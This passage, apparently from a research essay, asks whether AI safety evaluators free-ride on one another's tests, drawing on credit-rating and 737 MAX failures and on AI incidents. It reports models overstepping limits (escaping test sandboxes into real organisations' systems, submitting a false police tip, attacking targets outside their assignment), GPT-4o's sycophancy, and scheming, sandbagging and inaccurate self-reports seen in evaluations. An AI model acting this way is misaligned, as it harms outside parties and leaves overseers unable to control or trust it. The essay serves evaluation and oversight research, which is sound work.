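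In the teams, one agent acted as manager and split the program into eight parts, one for each of the other agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. They had another AI model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. The gap between teams and single agents averaged 24 points across the models. It fell to 18 points when controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, 17 when controlling for whether any had noticed the harm, and 4 when controlling for whether any had tried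 to fix it.

So missing tests account for roughly a quarter of the gap, and the agents' failure to act on what they had seen accounts for about half. The split depends partly on the order in which the three steps enter the calculation. On a second task, a program to recommend news articles, the gaps were smaller, and these behaviours explained them consistently for only one of the five models.

Each agent had its own part to finish, and none was responsible for the safety of the whole program. This isn't free-riding in the economic sense, because the agents gained nothing by doing less. AI evaluation has a similar division of labour. One organisation tests for biological risks, another for deception and a third for cyberattacks. Each could do its job well while nobody tested for a danger that involves all three.

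Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. This remedy hasn't been tested with people or with models from other companies.

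### Credit ratings before 2008

Experiments last hours or weeks, but some industries have relied on shared inspections for decades. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled American home loans into securities and sold them around the world. Few buyers checked the loans themselves, and most relied on ratings from three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Anyone could use a rating once an agency had published it.

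The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, concluded in 2011 that investors had often relied blindly on credit ratings. Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Evaluator bias is part of the explanation. The bank that created a security chose the agency and paid for the rating, so an agency that was too strict could lose business. But Moody's had also left some investigations undone. According to the commission, it had no model designed for subprime securities, which contained loans to borrowers with poor credit, until late 2006. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 of these securities. Its earlier models also gave too little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. An agency with no conflict of interest would have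 made the same mistake if it had used the same models.

Clayton Holdings, which banks hired to check samples of loans, found that 28% of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007 failed to meet the lenders' own standards. The banks bought many of the failing loans anyway, and investors never saw the results. This resembles the worst case in the earlier model of sharing, where everyone checks less because they expect to hear about any problem, but nobody reports the problems they find.

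The commission's evidence doesn't show how much investors would have checked if there had been no ratings. Regulations required some investors to hold highly rated securities and let banks hold less capital against such securities. These rules made ratings a substitute for checking. Something similar could happen in AI if a law accepted a clean result on one named test suite as proof that a model was safe.

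Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge risk. It also created an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine each rating agency every year. Under a separate SEC rule, a bank that hires one rating agency to rate this kind of security must give other rating agencies the same information so that they can publish their own ratings, but nobody pays them to do this work. Banks still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

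### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under agreements between governments, regulators in other countries accept most of the FAA's findings on American aircraft and examine only selected parts themselves. This spares each country from repeating years of work. 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

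In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. The panel reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete system, and that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge whether it was safe. The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the panel found signs that some of them had been under undue pressure.

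Pressure on employees could have biased what the FAA heard, but the missing evaluation was a separate problem, and it affected every country that relied on the certificate. Dozens of national approvals rested largely on the same American assessment of MCAS, though they looked like agreement among many inspectors. Foreign regulators might not have caught the fault even if each had done a full investigation, because they too would have started from Boeing's documents, which described the software in pieces.

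Foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. The European regulator then did its own review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft to return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Canada also did its own review and added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning. A US law passed in December 2020 required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf.

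The later reviews show that several regulators had the skill to examine the aircraft separately, but by then they knew from the two crashes which system to look at.

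## Do AI labs, evaluators and safety institutes run the same tests?

AI developers do most of the testing themselves, and many of their tests are private. No AI model depends on one shared inspection the way the 737 MAX did. But a few test suites keep reappearing, especially in cybersecurity and biology, and a handful of outside organisations test models from several companies.

### Tests on more than one system card

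Matching tests by name is a simple way to measure the overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 21 automated tests of dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and speeding up AI research, all run by OpenAI itself. At least three of them also appear in Anthropic's 2026 system cards. Irregular, a security company, ran a fourth shared test on OpenAI's model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Models tested |
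|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known software flaws into attacks that take control of a program | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long cyberattacks with many stages | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer 322 questions about laboratory problems | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5 |

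The true overlap is probably larger, because the count covers OpenAI's whole list but, for Anthropic, only the cybersecurity tests it highlighted in September, the virology test on its June card, and the tests Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Opus 5*.

Tests with the same name can also differ. OpenAI ran the May 2026 version of SEC-Bench Pro, which lacks the Linux tasks in the latest version, and replaced the part that scores the answers. Another company's score under the same name may therefore not be comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that each company gave useful details that the other two left out. These gaps make it harder to tell whether two companies ran the same test.

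About half of OpenAI's 21 tests use unpublished data or the company's internal systems. In one, the model predicts which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, and OpenAI checks the answers against an academic team's unreleased results. Another, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets, and only one of the flaws in them was publicly known. OpenAI can't safely share that test until the software's makers fix the flaws. Anthropic has private tests too, including one for finding flaws in open-source software.

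*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them, and finds that 68% of the evaluations are internal to the developer. That share would be much lower if every company were running the same public tests. But private tests could still resemble one another, and outsiders have no way to check.

### What OpenAI did with two shared suites

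GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even when OpenAI gave it the least time to reason. OpenAI suspects that the model's training data included some of the security flaws used in the test. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one from memory. So OpenAI built its own version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. On the new test, the model found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

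OpenAI also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test of whether a model stays within bounds. It hid a second prize, a decoy, in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

In both cases the shared suite was a starting point for new work, which is the opposite of free-riding. If the suite had still given useful scores, it might not have prompted as much of it.

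The UK AI Security Institute tested for a similar danger in a different way and got a different result. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went after targets outside its assignment, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, so the institute doesn't know whether it would do the same outside a simulation. Still, rerunning OpenAI's decoy test would probably have found no cases again.

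### The same testers, and the same starting points

Some evaluators work with several AI developers, even where the tests differ. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* describes a small group of outside evaluators that appears on system cards from different developers, with funding more concentrated than chance would produce. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models done in partnership with those companies, and one of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen done without their developers' partnership. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a single risk report and let METR publish it without their approval.

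An evaluator that works with four companies can apply what it learns at one to the others, but it also brings the same assumptions to all four. METR removed some supporting context from that report without marking each omission, so other evaluators can't always tell what evidence is missing and might be worth collecting again.

Developers may also choose similar tests because they consult similar people. Google DeepMind used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff to work out how someone might misuse Gemini 3 Pro for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI set provisional danger thresholds for its new biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Companies that draw on the same literature and the same small field of experts will probably worry about the same dangers, even if they haven't seen each other's results.

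### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of gaps in evaluation, and it concerns social harms such as bias and loss of privacy. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Each was scored from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave in seven categories, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

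These are the average scores for four large developers:

| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
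| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Working conditions of data and moderation staff | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The average score across all developers was 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders. Part of this difference comes from the method, which favors outsiders. A company's report scores zero on every category it leaves out, whereas Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside studies by searching for papers on each category.

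Outsiders gave the most thorough accounts of bias, sensitive content and unequal performance. They published almost nothing on the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators, and only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the subject. Outsiders can't investigate these conditions, or a model's energy use, unless the developer releases the facts.

Some reporting has also declined. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The score for bias fluctuated more, dropping to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovering to 1.09 the next quarter.

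Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, and several were blunt about the reasons. One said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or regulation requires them, and that their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Others mentioned staff shortages and a lack of good methods. Nobody quoted in the paper gave as a reason that somebody else was already doing the work.

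The study leaves out the joint tests by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, because those cover dangers such as biological weapons. It also measures only what companies reported, so it would miss any tests whose results they kept private.

### Forty benchmarks that don't agree

Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that there are too many tests with too little in common. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, or test suites, for AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails and running code. Two appeared in 2023, and the number grew fastest in 2025. Different teams developed them largely independently, with incompatible scoring.

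To see whether the choice of benchmark matters, one study ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time.

*W* can be converted into the average correlation between the rankings from two benchmarks:

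(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of benchmarks. With four benchmarks and a *W* of 0.10, the average correlation is −0.2. A model that did well on one benchmark did, if anything, slightly worse on the others, though with only twelve models this could easily be chance.

The four benchmarks could all be right despite these results, because they cover three different dangers: carrying out a user's harmful request, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email, and breaking rules to reach a goal. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

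The 40 benchmarks produce scores that are hard to compare, yet they have many of the same gaps. Most put the agent in a restricted, artificial setting. They concentrate on outside threats, such as malicious users, and pay less attention to dangers that come from the agent itself. Li, Fung and colleagues found that robustness was effectively untested.

### Who uses the published tests?

The people who build safety benchmarks often don't know whether AI developers use them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of these people between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any developer had adopted it. Those who worked in industry said they based their own safety decisions on red teams, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. One suspected that companies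 publish benchmarks partly for publicity.

The interviews covered only five people, who worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. OpenAI does use published suites in cybersecurity. But if these interviews are typical of work on social harms, free-riding on shared suites can't be the main problem there, because hardly anyone relies on them.

Maintenance may be a better place to look for free-riding. A benchmark goes out of date when language changes, when its questions appear in training data, or when every model scores close to 100%. Li, Tang and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to signal that a benchmark has expired. Everyone who uses a public suite would gain if someone kept it current, but none of them has to contribute. OpenAI told the maintainer of SEC-Bench Pro how it had improved the scoring, and it has retired several of its own tests because newer models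 had outgrown them. But OpenAI had a direct use for better scoring, and a benchmark that no large developer depends on might get no such help.

### Explanations other than free-riding

An evaluator short of time will leave gaps in its testing whether or not it knows about anyone else's work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks, as they had before. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. If limited time and access cause the gaps, the missing tests should be the ones that take longest, and evaluators should be asking to do more testing.

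Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and the model often realised that it was being tested. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Neither evaluator left work undone in the hope that another would do it, so these gaps are not examples of free-riding.

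Access terms can also discourage the most independent tests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators therefore withheld their private prompts, which nobody else had. Anthropic's filters also refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. OpenAI offered outside testers of GPT-5 different terms, under which it would keep none of their data where technically feasible, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

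Differences in cost would produce a different pattern, in which rich organisations run tests that poorer ones can't. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser for 29 hours, with up to 64 copies working together, and then for another 12 hours on the official release. Few outside evaluators could afford that. But cost is a poor explanation for why developers don't report energy use, because they already have much of the data.

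Fear of bad publicity or legal trouble explains that silence better. If this is the reason, gaps should appear where a result would embarrass the company, even if the test is cheap. Developers used to do environmental reporting but stopped, which fits this explanation. The interviews also support it, although they give clearer evidence about why companies don't report results than about why they don't run tests.

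A fourth explanation is that the market rewards dramatic findings. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results about a model's abilities can help its developer, since a model that could hack a bank is also an impressive product. This would lead everyone to test cybersecurity and biology, the areas the shared suites cover. But those are also the areas where a failure could do the most harm, and OpenAI's safety rules require it to test them, so the overlap is equally consistent with market incentives and with concern about risk.

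In the study of social harms, developers and outsiders both gave the most attention to sensitive content and almost none to working conditions. This is nearly the reverse of free-riding. If developers were free-riding, they would do least where outsiders do most. Both groups seem to test what is easy to measure and what customers worry about. The findings on bias fit free-riding a little better, because some large developers cut back on a subject that outsiders covered well, but an interviewee gave a political reason for the cutback.

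The evidence favours time, access and cost as explanations for gaps in outside evaluators' testing. For developers' silence on social harms, it favours publicity and the lack of a business reason to look. Free-riding remains possible, but nobody has shown that an evaluator dropped a test because someone else had run it. Short access could also cause free-riding, because an evaluator with three days has much more reason to rely on a colleague's results than one with three months.

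### Repeating tests and acting on the results

Developers rarely promise publicly that an outsider will repeat their tests. Google DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can help confirm a developer's claims in appropriate contexts. Neither statement requires a company to let anyone check a particular result.

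Labs and outside evaluators do sometimes run the same test. OpenAI and SecureBio both gave GPT-6 Astra the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, so the model refused about 7% of the questions and got about 60% of the rest right. SecureBio, which leaves out refusals, reported 57.8%. The gap between 60% and 57.8% is about seven questions, and the two may have tested slightly different versions of the model. The repeat gives some assurance that OpenAI scored the test properly, but both scores depend on the same 322 questions.

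Even when outsiders find something new, it is hard to tell whether anyone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met the paper's criteria for significant risk, and companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of them. Governments took up 40 of the 211 in policy, but only one case led to binding action.

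The real rate of inaction could be lower than 86%, because that figure is based only on public responses. A response counted only if the company described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding, so a company that fixed the flaw quietly would be counted with those that ignored it.

Developers can free-ride on outside evaluators only by using their findings, and there is little public sign that they do. When developers don't say whether they acted on a finding, the next evaluator also has a harder time deciding what to test. It can't tell whether a known flaw is still there, so it has to either spend part of a short testing period checking or assume that the developer has fixed it.

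## Have failures been missed because everyone relied on the same tests?

AI developers' tests have missed several failures since 2025, but none of the best-documented ones can be firmly blamed on free-riding. The closest case is a set of security incidents in 2026, in which a developer and its contractor may each have relied on the other to do a basic check.

To blame free-riding for a missed failure, three things have to be true:

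- Someone took a shared or published result to cover the danger.
- Another evaluator could have searched for the danger and didn't.
- The record shows that it held back because of that result.

A missed failure is an ordinary oversight if nobody relied on a shared result, and it comes from a lack of access, time or money if nobody else could have searched for it. Organisations seldom record why they didn't run a test, so free-riding could easily happen without leaving enough evidence to meet this standard.

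### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

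The update's results on OpenAI's usual sets of test questions looked good. The company's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

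That approval was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and that model will then score well in the trial. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

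OpenAI's account doesn't mention relying on anyone else's results. Outside evaluators had little chance to find the problem before launch, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. So this was a case of OpenAI overruling a warning from its own staff, not of free-riding between organisations.

OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and "mirroring", but their work hadn't become part of the launch process. Something similar to free-riding could have happened inside the company if the launch team had assumed that these researchers were checking for sycophancy, when nobody was. OpenAI gives no sign that the team assumed this.

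After a few days of real use, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, included a sycophancy test.

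### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models. They published the results at the same time in August. The tests covered sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports no extreme misbehaviour in any of the models tested. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

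OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the "instruction hierarchy", which sets whose instructions take priority when they conflict. It also tested for scheming in artificial situations designed to put models under pressure. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* says reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest scheming rates, and the average was below 25%. Some models openly described schemes in their reasoning, while others deliberately underperformed or gave misleading explanations.

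The misuse result is the most useful one here because a competitor's tests found something worth reporting about a danger OpenAI already tested for. Malicious users were the main subject of the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch. The result doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the problem, because Anthropic ran its tests with some safeguards switched off, and OpenAI may have known how its models behaved without them. The scheming results are even harder to count as missed failures, since both companies were already looking for that sort of behaviour.

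Other evaluators could have run similar tests earlier, at least with the safeguards on, because customers could already use the models. But there is no evidence that anyone held back because they trusted OpenAI's or Anthropic's published results, so the exercise doesn't meet the standard for free-riding. It is better evidence that a second organisation's tests can add something even where the first has already tested.

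Neither company seems to have published a second round of tests, although much newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Both now give access to outside evaluators such as METR, which may have made another exchange seem less necessary.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it shouldn't have on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on protected data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

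In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records. They hadn't known about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police objected to hearing nothing for months.

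Anthropic was in the best position to notice, because it had the record of what Claude did. The police had the tip but no indication that an AI had written it, and the spam filter made it less likely that anyone would read it. Outside evaluators had almost no chance of noticing, because they usually test a copy of a model and don't see what a company's other copies are doing. Anthropic failed to monitor its own tests, so this was not a case of one evaluator relying on another.

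Some of the delay was the time it took to find the tip. Anthropic found these cases during a review of its models' activity, which it began in July after OpenAI prompted it to look.

### A disclosure that led to more searching

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs and, by the next day, had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

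This is the opposite of free-riding. OpenAI's discovery made it more likely that Claude had a similar problem but couldn't settle whether it did, so Anthropic had to look for itself. In some of the economic models, too, one party's success leads the others to search more. (Anthropic also had a selfish reason to hurry. It would have looked much worse if a victim had found the intrusion first.)

The same incidents also offer the best candidate for a case of free-riding. They all happened in test environments connected with Irregular, the security company that also ran one of the tests on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

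Somebody wrongly assumed that the environment was sealed, and neither company checked, although both could have. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, and that either company could have read the records more thoroughly.

The reason is unclear. Each company may have thought the other had cut the connection, which would be very close to free-riding, or they may have had different ideas about how the test was supposed to work. Anthropic's account fits either explanation. Even the first would involve an assumption about test equipment, not a published result about a model's safety, so free-riding is possible but unproven.

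### What the first search missed

Anthropic's July search also missed a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search overlooked the records containing it, which came from tests with internet access. Anthropic's staff, rather than METR, found the records in August, because they were gathering material for METR's outside review.

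Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence about incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no such signs or that Claude doesn't recognise as misbehaviour. Any blind spot in Claude could affect both the model that acts and the model that reviews the record.

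The UK AI Security Institute found a related problem by setting up its tests differently and deliberately giving Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

By comparison, Anthropic's July search found six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 43 runs would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing at least one case. The two figures cover different models, tasks and kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't estimate the same thing. But the institute succeeded by creating conditions in which the failure was common, not by running more tests.

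### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a monitor that watches for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the monitor might not have stopped the false police tip, because that task was supposed to use real web pages.

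In October, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its models there. It also began changing its training to make Claude less likely to work around a restriction when it can't finish a task. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

Testing models without internet access protects outsiders but makes some failures harder to find before release. A model that behaves well on an imitation website may not behave well on a real one. In its July report, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to balance realistic tests against the risks they create. If every evaluator cuts off internet access, their tests will all have the same gap, even if none of them is free-riding.

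### A problem that OpenAI's own tests caught

A developer can find a serious problem without outside help. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the launch had been due in October and that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

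Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes both evaluations.

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025, it had no launch test for sycophancy and overruled the people who sensed a problem. In 2026 it had tests for the behaviour in question and acted on the results, even though that meant giving up a planned product. OpenAI had promised to act on such tests after the GPT-4o update, but one decision doesn't prove that the promise was the cause.

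The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a developer doesn't always leave the search for failures to outside evaluators when they are available. But comparing a new model with an old one on an existing test is easier than finding a failure the developer has no test for, and the decision is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have done the latter.

### Why known failures are a poor sample

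People can investigate a failure only after somebody has found it. If the worst harm from free-riding comes from failures it leaves undiscovered, most of that harm will be missing from the record.

Suppose AI models have 100 serious failures. Sixty are in areas where evaluators search separately, and they find 90% of those. The other 40 are in areas where each evaluator relies on the others, and they find only 10% of those.

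| | Evaluators search separately | Evaluators rely on one another |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 60 | 40 |
| Failures found | 54 | 4 |
| Failures not found | 6 | 36 |

Areas where evaluators rely on one another account for 36 of the 42 undiscovered failures (86%) but only four of the 58 known ones (7%). Three known failures picked at random would have an 80% chance of including none from those areas. Finding no clear example of free-riding in three cases is therefore only slight evidence that free-riding is rare.

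Real cases aren't a random sample either. Sycophancy was noticed quickly because many people were talking to the model. The January break-in, which few people could have noticed, went undetected in Anthropic's records until August. A failure that does its harm slowly, or affects people nobody thinks to ask, could go unnoticed for much longer.

The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves. They can describe what went wrong in a test they ran, but they are less likely to report skipping a test because another company seemed to have run it already. They would have no incident to explain unless somebody later found the missed failure.

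## Would requiring several different evaluators widen the search?

Requiring several evaluators would probably widen the search if the rule made them search differently. Simply adding a second organisation might help little, and two organisations can together do less work than one would have done alone. Most current rules and pledges call for an outsider to check a developer but don't require the outsider to look anywhere new.

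Evaluators can differ in their employers, their funders, their methods, the threat they have in mind, the languages and regions they know, and the AI models they use to run or score tests. Some of these differences matter much more than others.

### Nine teams and one website

The best-known evidence that different teams find different things comes from website design. In a study called CUE-2, nine organisations independently tested Hotmail, an email website, for anything that would confuse or obstruct its users. Together they found 310 different problems (Molich, Ede and colleagues, 2004, *Comparative usability evaluation*). Of these, 232 (75%), including some serious ones, were reported by only one team. Only two problems came up in six or more reports.

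Leaving out one of the nine teams would have lost about 26 problems on average (232 divided by nine). A tenth team would probably have found nearly as many new ones.

The teams chose their own tasks and test users, which explains some of the variety. But even on tasks that most of them used, about 70% of the findings were unique to one team. People watching a user struggle with the same task notice different things. An automatically scored test suite doesn't allow for such differences, because it measures the same thing whoever runs it.

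The 75% figure probably overstates the real differences. Somebody had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same problem, and some problems that only one team reported may not have troubled real users.

In a later study in the series, *Comparative usability evaluation (CUE-4)* (Molich and Dumas, 2008), 17 teams examined a hotel's website. Nine watched people use it, and eight relied on expert reviewers. The choice of method made no practical difference to the kinds of problem found, although 60% of the 340 problems were again reported by only one team each. So requiring evaluators to use methods with different names might not change much.

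### Opening the search to the public

Public red-teaming exercises bring in people whom AI companies don't employ. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three such exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024. They argue that in-house red teams miss harms because their members are too alike and use the developer's categories of harm instead of the ones users would choose.

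The first exercise was part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the US could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models misbehave in set situations, for example by giving harmful food advice in a meal planner or revealing the plot of a film.

Thirty of the highest scorers then met at a security conference, where they attacked office software from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide. Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) says that the group found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that some of NIST's risk categories were too poorly defined to use. NIST had finished a report on the exercise but not published it, so other evaluators couldn't learn from the details.

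Singapore's government ran the third exercise, which looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues say it produced data for new test suites. This by-product is useful because one unusual search can improve the tests everybody else uses.

None of the three exercises shows how much more a varied group of evaluators finds for the same effort. To measure that, a developer's own red team would have to attack the same models for the same number of hours. The Singapore exercise is the most relevant to blind spots, because it brought in people who could test in languages other than English.

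### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

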